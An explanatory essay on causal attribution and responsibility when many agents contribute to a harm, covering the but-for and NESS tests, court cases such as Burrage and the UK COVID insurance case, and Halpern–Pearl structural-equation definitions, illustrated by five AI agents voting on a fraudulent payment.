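# Causal attribution and degree of responsibility when many agents contribute to a harm

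## What is being asked when a harm has many contributors?

Causal attribution means finding which acts or events brought about a particular outcome. This is fairly easy when one person breaks a window, but hard when many contributors (people, firms or pieces of software) act at about the same time and the harm results from their combined acts, as when several factories discharge into one river. Lawyers need rules for such cases because somebody has to pay for the harm. Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to state the rules precisely enough to calculate with, and psychologists have tested how well the results match people's judgments.

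To ask what caused a harm is to look for an *actual cause*, an event that caused a particular outcome on a particular occasion. In *Pearl on Actual Causation*, the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock (2021) gives the example of a girl, Suzy, who throws a stone at a window and breaks it. Calling her throw the cause is a claim about that throw, that window and how events unfolded, not about how often stones break windows in general. People usually make such claims after the fact, and care about them because they tend to lead to praise, blame or having to pay for damage.

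### Four questions

Someone who asks who was "responsible" for a harm may want to know any of the following:

1. Was this agent's act an actual cause of the harm?
2. How much did it contribute, compared with the other causes?
3. How much blame does the agent deserve?
4. What must the agent pay or suffer?

Someone who causes a harm may not be to blame for it. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, the computer scientist Joseph Halpern (2018) describes a doctor whose treatment kills a patient because the drug is dangerous to people with high blood pressure. The treatment caused the death, but if the doctor had no idea of the side effect, he is perhaps not to blame, though a court may care less about what he knew than about what he should have known.

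*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) explains what blame and liability require besides causation. It starts from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's distinction between causal, role, legal and moral responsibility, where role responsibility means the tasks and duties that come with a position. On its account, an outcome is morally attributable to someone only if that person caused it, could in practice have chosen otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. Blame also requires that the person fell short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care. In negligence law, the defendant must have owed the claimant a duty of care and breached it, the breach must have caused the harm, and the harm must have been within the scope of the duty. The paper also cites guidance from NHS England, which runs the English health service, advising people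 who investigate patient safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" because readers take it to imply blame.

Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for an employee's wrong, and *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI, notes that a party can be responsible in this way without having contributed causally at all. The philosopher Christian List makes a related point in an interview with Franklin and Rachman (2026, *Q&A*): a corporation can be liable, and can pay compensation, even where no employee, manager or board member is individually liable. Punishment can also fall on only one of several contributors. After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, only the safety driver was held criminally liable. Prosecutors did not charge the company's self-driving division, despite what Porter and colleagues describe as well-documented engineering failures.

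Philosophers disagree about whether one cause can contribute more than another to a harm. Bernstein, in *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*, takes a person's responsibility to depend partly on the size of their causal contribution. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, deny that causing comes in degrees. They discuss a case from the philosopher Carolina Sartorio in which three people each tip ten litres of toxic liquid towards a lake. All of the first person's liquid reaches the water, all of the second's evaporates, and a single drop of the third's gets through. Baron and colleagues argue that the first person caused more pollution than the third but was not "more of a cause".

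Another argument is that the available measures of causal contribution conflict. Suppose lightning starts a forest fire on a day when a careless smoker is also in the forest. One measure ranks causes by how much difference they made. Oxygen ranks above lightning on this measure, because there could have been no fire without oxygen, whereas the smoker might have started one without the lightning. Another measure ranks causes by how close each came to being enough for the fire. Lightning ranks first on this measure, because it made a fire very likely, while forests always contain oxygen and seldom burn.

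Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026), in *Degrees of Token Causality*, accept that measures of causal degree conflict but still defend the use of degrees. They argue that people grade causes readily and consistently in experiments, that scientists faced with a hundred contributing factors need some way to pick out the large ones, and that neither use requires a single correct scale. They concede that degrees of causation cannot set degrees of moral responsibility. A figure such as "30 per cent responsible" therefore means little until one knows which measure produced it. The answer about the lake also does not carry over to every harm. Litres of poison can be traced to the person who poured them, but some harms either happen or do not, and in those cases no contributor causes a separate portion.

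### Five agents and a payment

AI developers have begun to produce cases of this all-or-nothing kind. An AI agent usually means a program built around a language model that plans a step, carries it out with software tools, observes the result and repeats. *Agent team* (Rijo, 2026) describes groups of agents that split a goal into tasks, claim work from a shared list and message one another. Sixteen agents running Anthropic's Claude built a C compiler of 100,000 lines in this way. For *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted companies and found that by mid-2026 few outside software development were deliberately connecting agents to one another. They expect such connections to become more common, including between agents that belong to different organisations. They write that attribution is a matter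 of keeping records for a single agent, but that with several, investigators may have to reconstruct a chain of actions afterwards, and some failures have no single faulty link.

Harm is harder to attribute when it involves AI agents built by different parties. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) describes causation spread over developers, platform operators and the people who maintain agents' add-on skills, in proportions that none of them designed. According to the legal study *Operational Agency* (2026), it may be impossible to trace a harmful act to any one person's choices on platforms where thousands of separately deployed agents influence one another. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds essential gaps in current liability law, especially for the companies that develop the models.

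A small example can illustrate most of these difficulties. A firm uses five software agents to screen outgoing payments. The agents vote simultaneously to approve or reject each payment, without seeing one another's votes, and all five votes count equally. The system releases a payment when at least three agents approve it. One day, at least three agents approve a fraudulent payment, and the firm loses the money.

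Porter and colleagues hold, in line with current law and most philosophers, that an AI system can be a cause and can have tasks but cannot bear moral or legal responsibility, because it cannot choose to act otherwise. If they are right, we can ask whether the five agents caused the loss and how much each contributed, but questions of blame and payment concern the people and firms who built, configured and deployed them.

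Under the *but-for test*, which common-law courts use widely, an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. To apply the test to the payment, we suppose that one agent that approved had rejected instead, keep the other four votes the same, and recount.

| Actual vote | Vote if one approving agent had rejected | Does the payment still go out? | Approvals that pass the but-for test |
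|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 4–1 | Yes | None |
| 4–1 | 3–2 | Yes | None |
| 3–2 | 2–3 | No | All three |

After a 3–2 vote, the test sensibly counts each of the three approvals as a cause and neither rejection as one. After a 5–0 vote, it counts no single approval as a cause, because the payment would still have gone out if any one agent had rejected it. Yet the payment went out only because the agents approved it. Perversely, if the three approvals in the 3–2 case came from badly configured agents, configuring the other two just as badly would mean that none of the original three approvals counted as a cause. The five approvals together do pass the test, since five rejections would have stopped the payment, but that doesn't show whether agent 2's approval was a cause.

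### Three patterns that cause trouble

The 5–0 vote is a case of *overdetermination* because there were more contributions than the harm needed, so removing any one would not have prevented it. In an everyday example, Suzy and Billy throw stones that hit a window at the same instant, each hard enough to break it alone. Neither throw passes the but-for test, but Hitchcock reports that most people still judge that both throws caused the window to break.

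In *pre-emption*, one act causes the harm and so prevents another from causing it, as it otherwise would have. Billy is ready to throw a stone at a window but lets Suzy throw first, and she breaks it. If she had not thrown, Billy would have thrown and broken it. Suzy's throw plainly broke the window, but it fails the but-for test. According to Hitchcock, this defect in the test has been known since at least 1925. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) uses another version, in which both children throw and Suzy's stone hits the window first.

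The but-for test fails in the same way whether the two stones land together or Suzy throws first and Billy, though ready, never throws. But people want different answers in the two cases. In the first, both children broke the window, while in the second, only Suzy did. Relaxing the test to count every act that could have produced the harm as a cause would therefore go too far, because Billy's would count in the second case too. The NESS test used by lawyers, which is based on a set of actual conditions sufficient for the harm, and the Halpern–Pearl definitions from computer science, which also allow changes to other contributors' acts, are two attempts at a better test.

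*Joint necessity* is the reverse of overdetermination, because the harm needed every one of several contributions. Halpern's example is a forest so wet that it burns only if lightning strikes and an arsonist also drops a match. The but-for test works well enough for identifying causes here, since the fire required both the lightning and the match. It does not work for measuring each contributor's share. In the 3–2 vote, each approving agent made the whole difference between a loss and no loss. If the payment was for $90,000 and each agent's share is the difference it made, the three shares come to $270,000. Each agent's developer could also truthfully point out that its approval alone would have released nothing. A method for dividing a loss, such as the Shapley value, therefore needs something other than a but-for comparison repeated for each agent.

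### Writing the case as equations

When these stories are told in words, the listener has to fill in a lot, especially what would have happened to everything else if one act had been different. A *structural-equation model* makes that explicit with a set of variables and an equation for each that gives its value in terms of the others. The computer scientist Judea Pearl brought such models to the study of actual causation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* describes them as currently the most popular way to connect causes with claims about what would have happened otherwise.

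For the payment, let A₁ to A₅ stand for the agents' votes, with 1 for approve and 0 for reject, and let R be 1 if the system releases the payment and 0 if it does not. The equation for the release is

R = 1 if A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅ ≥ 3, and R = 0 otherwise.

Each vote also has an equation. For agent 1 it is A₁ = U₁, where U₁ is a background variable that represents whatever makes the agent approve or reject (its instructions, its training, the documents it is given) and whose value is set outside the model. The other four agents' equations have the same form. A *context* is one setting of all the background variables. The context (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) produces the 5–0 vote, and (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) produces a 3–2 vote. As long as no variable depends on itself through a loop, the context determines the values of all the other variables.

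An *intervention* replaces a variable's equation with a chosen value and recomputes whatever depends on that variable. For example, M[A₁ ← 0] is the model M with agent 1 forced to reject. Formally, X = x is a but-for cause of Y = y when both hold in M and Y differs from y in M[X ← x′] for some other value x′. In the 5–0 context, M[A₁ ← 0] gives a sum of 4 and R stays at 1. In the 3–2 context, the sum is 2 and R drops to 0.

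The equals sign works in one direction only, like an assignment in a computer program. If a bank employee freezes the transfer, which is the intervention R ← 0, the five votes stay as they were. Changes run only from votes to release, so in the model the missing money is not a cause of the approvals.

Halpern argues that a model with causal arrows built into it can explain causes without circularity, because the equations describe only what would follow from interventions, and people often agree about that while disagreeing about what caused a particular event. He also accepts that the choice of variables matters. For example, a model of a man's lung cancer with no variable for smoking can never yield smoking as the cause. Hitchcock requires any model to reproduce what actually happened and to imply only true claims about what would have happened.

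The second requirement matters in practice. Suppose the firm sets up agent 4 as a backup that approves exactly when agent 3 rejects, so its equation is A₄ = 1 − A₃. Agents 1, 2 and 3 approve the fraudulent payment and agent 5 rejects it. Agent 4 also rejects it, because agent 3 approved. The vote is 3–2, with the same agents on each side as before. Agents 1 and 2 still pass the but-for test, but agent 3 no longer does. If agent 3 were forced to reject, agent 4 would approve in its place, the sum would still be 3, and the money would go out. This is pre-emption, with agent 4 in Billy's position. A log of the votes and the outcome would look identical in the two cases. To tell them apart, an investigator has to find out what agent 4 would have done if agent 3 had rejected.

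## Which tests do courts use to decide who caused a harm?

Courts also separate causing a harm from being liable for it. *Causation and the Law* (Fumerton and Kress, 2001) illustrates the difference with a far-fetched accident. Someone recklessly throws a stone and stuns a bird, which drops into a smokestack, catches fire, flies out and dies over a fireworks factory. The fireworks explode and shake a flowerpot off a windowsill ten blocks away, and the pot lands on someone's head. The throw caused the injury, but the thrower would probably not be liable, because nobody could have foreseen it.

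Lawyers call the link between the throw and the injury *factual cause*. They have often used "legal cause" or "proximate cause" when discussing liability, and Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, say this double use of the word "cause" has created a good deal of confusion. The but-for test, the "substantial factor" test and the NESS test all concern factual cause.

Courts start with the but-for test, and in most cases they need nothing else. In a negligence case, they ask whether the harm would have happened if only the wrongful part of the defendant's conduct were removed. If a speeding driver hits a pedestrian, the court asks what would have happened if the driver had kept to the limit. Likewise, if a firm sues the developer of a badly configured payment agent over a fraudulent payment, the court asks what a properly configured agent would have done, since it might have approved the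 payment too.

### A death from several drugs

Joshua Banka, a long-time drug user, died in April 2010 after a binge that included oxycodone and heroin. Marcus Burrage had sold him the heroin. Under federal law a dealer gets at least 20 years in prison if death "results from" the use of the drug. Two medical experts testified that the heroin had contributed to the death, but neither could say whether Banka would have lived without it. The trial judge told the jury that a contributing cause was enough, and the jury convicted.

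In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), all nine US Supreme Court justices agreed to reverse that part of the conviction. The majority held that "results from" ordinarily means but-for causation. A but-for cause may act only in combination with other causes. For example, poison given to a man already weakened by several diseases is a but-for cause of his death if he would have lived without it. The prosecution had to show that the heroin made this kind of difference, and it could not.

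The majority defended its reading with a baseball game. If the first batter hits a home run, everyone would say that a 1–0 win resulted from it, but nobody would say that of a 5–2 win. The example is persuasive about the home run, but the same reasoning applies to the other four runs. The team would still win 4–2 without any one of the five, so by this reasoning the victory resulted from none of them, which is the same problem as in the 5–0 vote.

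The US Supreme Court's opinion in Burrage v. United States describes a victim whom one attacker stabs and another shoots at the same moment, each inflicting a fatal wound. Courts generally hold both attackers liable, though neither wound passes the but-for test. The justices neither accepted nor rejected that special rule, because no expert had testified that the heroin alone would have killed Banka, who had also taken other drugs.

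### Merging fires and the "substantial factor"

In the best-known cases of this kind, two fires start separately, merge and destroy property that either would have destroyed alone. In *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway* (1927), a locomotive had started one fire and the origin of the other was unknown. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held the railway liable for the whole loss, but suggested that the railway might not have been liable if the other fire had started naturally.

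This would be a strange remark about factual cause, since the origin of the other fire makes no difference to what the railway's fire did to the house. Wright and Puppe explain it better as a "no worse off" limitation, under which a wrongdoer may escape liability for a harm that would almost certainly have happened anyway through something for which nobody is responsible. The limitation restricts who must pay, but people often mistake it for the but-for test.

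Judges needed a test other than but-for causation to hold the railways liable. In another fire case in 1920, the Minnesota Supreme Court approved asking whether the railway's fire was a "material or substantial element" in the damage. The American Law Institute, a private body whose *Restatements* of the common law often influence judges, adopted similar "substantial factor" wording in 1934 and kept it in 1965.

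The phrase "substantial factor" gives a sensible result for the merging fires but doesn't explain how to reach it. In *Burrage*, the government argued for a version of the test. The majority asked whether it would be enough for the drug to make death 50 per cent more likely, or 15, or 5, and the government's lawyers could not say. The majority also cited a leading textbook, *Prosser and Keeton on Law of Torts*, which favours the substantial-factor rule but reports no decision, outside cases like the merging fires, applying it to an act that made no difference to the outcome. On that evidence, "substantial factor" was mostly a name for the exception that judges had already made for the fires.

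The American Law Institute dropped "substantial factor" as its test of factual cause in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, whose provisions on cause appeared in 2010. Section 26 makes the but-for test the general rule. Section 27 covers multiple sufficient causes. If each of several acts would have been a but-for cause of the harm at the same time without the others, each counts as a factual cause.

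Read literally, section 27 covers the two fires but not the 5–0 vote, because one approval without the other four would have released nothing. The official comments extend the rule with an example in which three people carelessly lean on a car parked at the edge of a mountain. Any two of them could have pushed it over, but none could have alone. Each is a factual cause, because each push was enough when combined with one other. By the same reasoning, each of the five approvals caused the loss. Section 36 excuses a person whose negligent act made only a trivial contribution to such a combination of acts, but it does so by limiting liability, not by denying that the act was a cause.

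Prosser and Keeton proposed a simpler rule. If the conduct of several people taken together is a but-for cause, but applying the but-for test to each person separately would clear them all, then each person's conduct is a cause. Under this rule, too, all five approvals are causes. But the rule doesn't define who belongs to the group. After a 4–1 vote, the five votes together pass the but-for test and no single vote does, so even the rejection would count as a cause unless the court had another reason to exclude it. According to the textbook, no judicial opinion had approved the rule by 1984, and the majority in *Burrage* declined to read it into the drug statute.

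### The pandemic and the bus

English judges faced this problem on a far larger scale after the UK government closed businesses in March 2020. Many businesses had insurance against losses resulting from a notifiable disease near their premises, typically within 25 miles. The insurers argued that the COVID-19 cases within range of any one business had made no difference, because there were so many cases elsewhere that the government would have acted anyway.

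The UK Supreme Court rejected this argument in *The Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021). The leading judgment gives the example of twenty people who together push a bus over a cliff when thirteen or fourteen would have been enough. No single person's push was necessary or sufficient, yet it seems right to call each of them a cause. In the same way, each case of the disease that had occurred by the date of a government measure was an equal cause of it. A policyholder therefore had to show only that at least one of those cases had occurred within the radius.

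The bus resembles the 5–0 vote more closely than the merging fires do, since either fire could have burned the house alone. It also shows why the insurers' fallback argument failed. They wanted the court to compare the number of cases inside the circle with the number outside and treat the larger group as the real cause. The UK Supreme Court called this unworkable and unreasonable. The outside group would always have been larger, so a policy covering an infectious disease would have paid nothing once the disease had spread.

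To reach this result, the court had to overrule a 2010 decision about a New Orleans hotel damaged in a hurricane. That decision allowed the insurer not to pay for business the hotel would have lost anyway because of damage to the rest of the city. Lord Hamblen and Lord Leggatt, who gave the main judgment in 2021, had both sided with the insurer in the earlier case, Lord Leggatt as one of the arbitrators and Lord Hamblen as the judge on appeal.

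*Arch* interprets insurance contracts, and its reasoning depends partly on the purpose of a disease clause, so it does not settle how an English court would decide a negligence claim with the same causal structure. Within insurance law, judges have extended its reasoning. Estates Gazette's *London International Exhibition Centre plc v Allianz Insurance plc and others* reports that in 2024 the Court of Appeal dismissed insurers' appeals over policies that covered disease at the business premises themselves, even though the but-for test was not satisfied.

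### The NESS test

Calling each person who pushes the bus a cause agrees with common sense, but an example isn't a test. The NESS test tries to state the rule behind it. Wright and Puppe trace the idea to John Stuart Mill, who argued in 1843 that what is sufficient for an effect is almost always a set of conditions, with none to spare, and not a single event. H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré brought it into legal theory in *Causation in the Law* (1959). The American legal scholar Richard Wright developed it and gave it its name in a series of papers that began with Wright (1985), in *Causation in Tort Law*. NESS stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". To apply it to an act and a harm:

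1. List the relevant conditions that actually held, including the act.
2. Choose from them a set that contains the act and is sufficient for the harm.
3. Take the act out of the set.
4. If the remaining conditions are no longer sufficient, the act is a cause.

One such set is enough. It doesn't matter if the act is superfluous in some larger set.

Wright's pollution example shows the difference this makes. Seven factories each discharge one unit of pollutant into a river, and five units are enough to do the damage. If any one factory had discharged nothing, six units would have remained, so no factory passes the but-for test. But factory 1 and any four others form a set whose five units are sufficient. Without factory 1, that set discharges only four, so factory 1 is a cause. The same reasoning applies to every other factory.

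NESS uses only conditions that really held, so leaving factories 6 and 7 out of the set does not assume that they discharged nothing. Applying the test means checking whether the five units in the set guarantee the damage.

For the payment, three approvals guarantee the release. Suppose that agent 1 approves in each of the following votes.

| Vote | Sets of exactly three approvals | Sets that include agent 1 | Causes under the but-for test | Causes under NESS |
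|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 10 | 6 | None | All five approvals |
| 4–1 | 4 | 3 | None | All four approvals |
| 3–2 | 1 | 1 | All three approvals | All three approvals |

A rejection never counts as a cause under NESS, because any set of votes that is sufficient with a rejection is also sufficient without it. NESS therefore avoids the fault in Prosser and Keeton's group rule. It also avoids the perverse result that the original three approvals stop being causes when two more agents are badly configured. When there are no spare votes, NESS and the but-for test give the same result. This is why Wright and Puppe regard the but-for test as a corollary of NESS that works only when the harm is not overdetermined.

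The case over Banka's death might have come out differently under this test. If the drugs' effects on his breathing simply added up, the heroin would have been a necessary element of some sufficient set, and so a cause, even if the other drugs were enough to kill him. Whether that is an advantage depends on what the test is used for. A broad test of cause is less harmful in a civil case, where judges have other ways to limit liability, than under a statute that imposes twenty years in prison on a finding of cause.

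### Pre-emption and the meaning of "sufficient"

Pre-emption is harder for NESS. Halpern takes up an example discussed by Wright, in which Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison can work. David's shot killed her, yet NESS seems to make Claire's act a cause of death. The poisoning and the drinking together appear sufficient for death, since people who drink this poison die, and the drinking would not be sufficient without the poisoning.

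Wright answers that the set containing the poison is incomplete. Poison kills only someone who is still alive when it takes effect, and Pamela was already dead by then, so the set lacks a condition it needs. David's shot belongs to a set whose conditions all held, so it is the cause.

Halpern does not think this works on the ordinary meaning of "sufficient". If Pamela drinks the poison, either she is alive when it takes effect and dies of it, or she is already dead. She ends up dead either way, so the poisoning and the drinking are already sufficient, and the further condition adds nothing. It is also unclear where the list of conditions should end. If some people are immune to the poison and there is an antidote, the set might also have to include the facts that Pamela was not immune and that nobody gave her the antidote.

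Fumerton and Kress argue that NESS faces a problem on either reading of "sufficient". If it means that, given the laws of nature, the harm always follows when the conditions hold, NESS gives wrong answers about pre-emption. If it means that the conditions are *causally* sufficient, so that the harm comes about through them, NESS would exclude the poison, but its definition of a cause would depend on already understanding what causing is.

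The payment example raises the same difficulty when agent 4 is a backup that approves exactly when agent 3 rejects. Agents 1, 2 and 3 cast the three votes that released the money. But the approvals of agents 1 and 2 guaranteed the release, because either agent 3 or agent 4 would cast the third. Agent 3's approval adds nothing to that guarantee, so it is not a cause on the first meaning of "sufficient".

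Wright's later formulation, which Halpern quotes, requires a cause to be part of "the complete instantiation of the antecedent of the relevant causal law". That is, the cause must be one of the conditions in a law of the form "whenever these conditions hold, that follows", and all of those conditions must have held. Here, the law is that three approvals release the payment. Agents 1, 2 and 3 gave the three approvals, so agent 3's vote was a cause. A law about agent 4 stepping in would not apply, because it requires agent 3 to have rejected the payment.

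This seems a fair reply to the charge of circularity, at least for a court's purposes. A toxicologist can find out how a poison kills by studying other deaths, without first deciding who killed Pamela. But the reply does not establish which causal laws there are, or which of them are "relevant". It also does not explain causation in terms of something else, because causal laws are part of the explanation.

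Fumerton and Kress raise the separate objection that NESS presupposes a deterministic world. If a poison kills nine in ten people who drink it, and nothing determines which ones, then no set of conditions is sufficient for any drinker's death. Nothing then counts as a cause under NESS, even when a person drinks the poison and dies of it.

Despite these criticisms, NESS remains in use in legal theory. Fumerton and Kress themselves call Wright's work the most successful and influential in the area in recent years. Two decades later, Wright's *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes* (2021) reported that academics generally accept the analysis and that courts increasingly do so once they learn of it, though Wright, as a proponent of NESS, is not a neutral judge of its acceptance.

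### NESS and structural equations

Halpern concludes that NESS needs a formal definition of sufficiency, which will probably require structural equations. NESS and the Halpern–Pearl definition tend to agree when nothing is pre-empted. If lightning and an arsonist's match could each have started a forest fire alone, NESS counts both as causes because each forms a sufficient set by itself, and the Halpern–Pearl definition also counts both. The Halpern–Pearl definition also gives the right answer in the shooting case, provided the model has a variable for whether Pamela was alive when the poison took effect. Adding variables for immunity and the antidote does not change that answer.

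The equations help because they separate what a set of votes makes happen from what tends to accompany it. One could require, for instance, that a sufficient set guarantee the outcome whatever values an intervention gives to the other variables. The approvals of agents 1 and 2 are then not sufficient, because they release nothing if agents 3, 4 and 5 are all forced to reject. Adding agent 3's approval makes the set sufficient. Claire's poisoning fails the same requirement, since an intervention can set "alive when the poison took effect" to no. The drawback is that one must trace a longer causal chain link by link, because an intervention on a middle link would cut it.

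Halpern also asks which facts may go into a set. For example, if a set may include the fact that one doctor did not treat a patient, it is unclear whether it may also include the same fact about each of 99 other doctors. A model at least makes this choice visible, because whoever builds it has to list its variables and their possible values.

The choice of which alternative actions to treat as possible can decide who counts as a cause. Halpern discusses a case from one of Wright's later papers in which one defendant discharges 15 units of effluent, another discharges 13, and 14 are enough to cause injury. The 15 units pass the but-for test. Whether the 13 units are also a cause depends on what the first defendant could have done. If he could only press a switch that released 15 units or none, they are not a cause, because neither option would make the injury depend on them. If he could have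 released any whole number of units, they are a cause, because had he released 4, the total would have been 17 with the 13 units and only 4 without them. Halpern thinks it reasonable for the answer to depend on the first defendant's options, and holds that the NESS test requires the same choice.

That is open to doubt. The first defendant put 15 units of effluent into the water however the switch works. Someone who treats NESS as a test of what physically happened could include just 4 of those units in the set and find that the second defendant's 13 were a cause in both versions. The switch seems to matter more to what the first defendant could have done differently than to what the second defendant's effluent did.

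This precision is useful only if the model fits the case. The philosopher Enno Fischer makes this a condition of using model-based definitions in law, in an article listed among PhilArchive's *Citations of The NESS Account of Natural Causation*. If a patient dies after taking a new heart drug and nobody knows whether the drug can kill, neither NESS nor a set of equations can supply the missing medical knowledge.

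### From cause to payment

None of these tests determines how much anyone should pay. Under NESS, each of the seven factories counts as a cause, and a factory that had discharged five units would count no differently from others that had discharged one.

When several events of about equal importance cause a loss, whether an insurer must pay can depend on the contract. In *The University of Exeter v Allianz Insurance PLC* (2023), builders had unearthed a German bomb from 1942, and a disposal team's controlled explosion had damaged student halls nearby. The policy excluded loss "occasioned by war". The trial judge found that the dropping of the bomb was the main cause of the damage, and that the insurer would owe nothing even if it was only one of two roughly equal causes. The Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal, explaining that an excluded cause usually defeats the claim when it operates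 alongside an insured one. In *Arch*, the other causes were uninsured but not excluded, so the policyholders could recover.

Under negligence law in many common-law jurisdictions, wrongdoers who together cause a single indivisible loss are each liable to the victim for all of it, and can then claim contributions from one another. If the developers of agents 1, 2 and 3 were all negligent, the firm could recover its $90,000 from any one of them, but could not collect more than that in total. The contributions usually depend on how badly each party behaved, and sometimes also on how strongly its conduct was connected to the harm. The economists Samuel Ferey and Pierre Dehez have proposed using the Shapley value to calculate them.

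Courts occasionally order payment without knowing who caused which harm. Many companies sold DES, a drug for pregnant women that injured some of their daughters, and years later the daughters often could not show which company's pills their mothers had taken. In *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989), New York's highest court made the companies pay according to their shares of the national market. A company that had sold the drug for use in pregnancy had to pay even if it proved that a particular mother had not taken its pills. Wright and Puppe regard such rules as second-best justice for harms whose causes the victims cannot prove.

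## How do structural-equation models identify the actual causes?

Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* gives the most influential definition of an actual cause in a structural-equation model. They first published it in 2001 and revised it in 2005, and Halpern revised it again in 2015. The definition applies the but-for test after changing other variables. Suppose fire A burns down a house shortly before fire B would have. Fire A fails the ordinary but-for test because the house would have burned without it. However, if firefighters had arrived too late to stop fire A but in time to stop fire B, the house would have survived without fire A. This imagined arrival is a *contingency*, a setting of other variables under which one tests whether the outcome depends on the suspected cause.

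The definition must limit which contingencies it allows, because the loss also depends on fire B under the contingency that nobody started fire A. Halpern and Pearl wanted to rule out contingencies that interfere with the process that actually destroyed the house. The three versions of the definition are attempts to state this restriction formally.

### Three conditions

In every version, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome, in a given model and context, if it meets three conditions:

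- AC1: X = x and the outcome both happened.
- AC2: under some permitted contingency, the outcome would not have happened if X had taken a different value.
- AC3: X = x contains nothing superfluous. If it is a group of events, no smaller group drawn from it also satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC1 rules out events that never took place. A cause can be a group of events, so AC3 rules out groups with unnecessary members. Halpern (2015) points out in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* that without AC3, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

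AC2 mostly determines which events count as causes, and the three versions of the definition differ in how they state it. All three allow the contingency to be empty, which leaves the ordinary but-for test, so any single event that passes that test is a cause under every version.

The 2001 version of AC2 has two parts. Before applying them, we divide the model's non-background variables into a set W that the contingency may alter and a set Z that contains the rest, including X.

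- AC2(a): for some values w and some alternative value x′, the outcome does not happen in M[X ← x′, W ← w].
- AC2(b): the outcome does happen in M[X ← x, W ← w], and it still happens if we also return any of the variables in Z to their actual values.

Part (a) applies the but-for test under the contingency. Part (b) requires X = x to be enough for the outcome under that contingency, even when we set intermediate variables back to their actual values.

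### Two rocks and one bottle

In the standard test case for pre-emption, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks accurately at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. A good definition should count her throw, but not his, as a cause of the bottle shattering.

The simplest model has a variable for each throw, ST and BT, and one for whether the bottle shatters, BS. Its only equation of interest is BS = 1 if ST = 1 or BT = 1. Under the contingency that Billy does not throw, the bottle shatters if and only if Suzy throws, so her throw is a cause under the 2001 and 2005 versions. The same argument with the names swapped makes Billy's throw a cause too. Because the equation is symmetric in the two throws, and describes two rocks landing together just as well as one arriving first, no definition applied to this model could distinguish Suzy's throw from Billy's.

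Halpern and Pearl therefore added two variables, SH for "Suzy's rock hits the bottle" and BH for "Billy's rock hits the intact bottle". The equations become:

- SH = ST
- BH = 1 if BT = 1 and SH = 0
- BS = 1 if SH = 1 or BH = 1

| Intervention | ST | BT | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Billy does not throw | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
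| Neither throws | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Suzy does not throw, and BH stays at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For Suzy, the contingency is again that Billy does not throw. The bottle then shatters if she throws and stays intact if she does not, and returning SH or BH to its actual value makes no difference. Her throw therefore satisfies both parts of AC2.

For Billy, the matching contingency is that Suzy does not throw. The bottle then survives if he does not throw either, so his throw passes part (a). But his rock did not hit the bottle, so part (b) allows us to return BH to its actual value of 0. The bottle then survives even though he throws, as in the last row, so his throw fails part (b). No other contingency works for him, so his throw is not a cause.

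This result depends on the modeller writing into the equation for BH that Suzy's rock arrives first. That seems reasonable, since anyone investigating a broken bottle would also need to know which rock hit it.

### Why the definition changed twice

A case that Hopkins and Pearl published in 2003 exposed a fault in the 2001 version. Ann loads Bob's gun, but Bob doesn't shoot. Carl loads and fires his own gun, and a prisoner dies. The variables A, B and C represent Ann loading, Bob shooting, and Carl loading and shooting. The prisoner dies (D = 1) if A and B are both 1 or if C is 1. Ann's loading plainly did not cause the death. Yet under the contingency that Bob shoots and Carl does not, the prisoner dies only if Ann has loaded the gun. Both parts of AC2 therefore hold, and Ann's act is a cause under the 2001 version.

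The 2005 version strengthened part (b) by requiring that the outcome also happen when we make only some of the contingency's changes. If we stop Carl and leave Bob as he was, nobody shoots and the prisoner lives, so Ann's loading no longer counts as a cause.

More counterexamples followed. In one by Brad Weslake, a lamp has three switches, each with positions −1, 0 and 1, and lights when at least two of them match. Switch A is at 1 and the other two are at −1. The 2005 version counts switch A's position as a cause of the light being on, even though it seems to have nothing to do with it. The reason is that if switch B had been at 1, the lamp would be on with A at 1 and off with A at 0.

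In Jonathan Livengood's example, one candidate wins an election by 17 votes to 2. The two people who voted for the loser are not causes of the victory. But if the ballot also lists a third candidate, who gets no votes, those two voters count as causes under the 2001 and 2005 versions. If eight of the winner's supporters had voted for the third candidate, the winner would lead that candidate by 9 votes to 8, and one of the loser's supporters could force a tie by switching to the third candidate too.

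Both examples rely on a contingency in which people or switches do things they never did. The 2015 version forbids this. A contingency may only hold variables at the values they actually had, which we can write as w*:

- AC2 (2015): for some set W and some alternative value x′, the outcome does not happen in M[X ← x′, W ← w*].

The 2015 version doesn't need part (b), because if X also keeps its actual value, everything happens as it really did. It is simpler to state and compute, and it is stricter. Halpern proves that any part of a cause under this version is a cause by itself under both earlier ones.

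In the refined model of the bottle, we hold BH (whether Billy's rock hits) at its actual value of 0 and stop Suzy from throwing. The bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. To show that Billy's throw is a cause, we would need to hold SH (whether Suzy's rock hits) at 0. Its actual value was 1, and we can hold variables only at their actual values, so his throw is not a cause.

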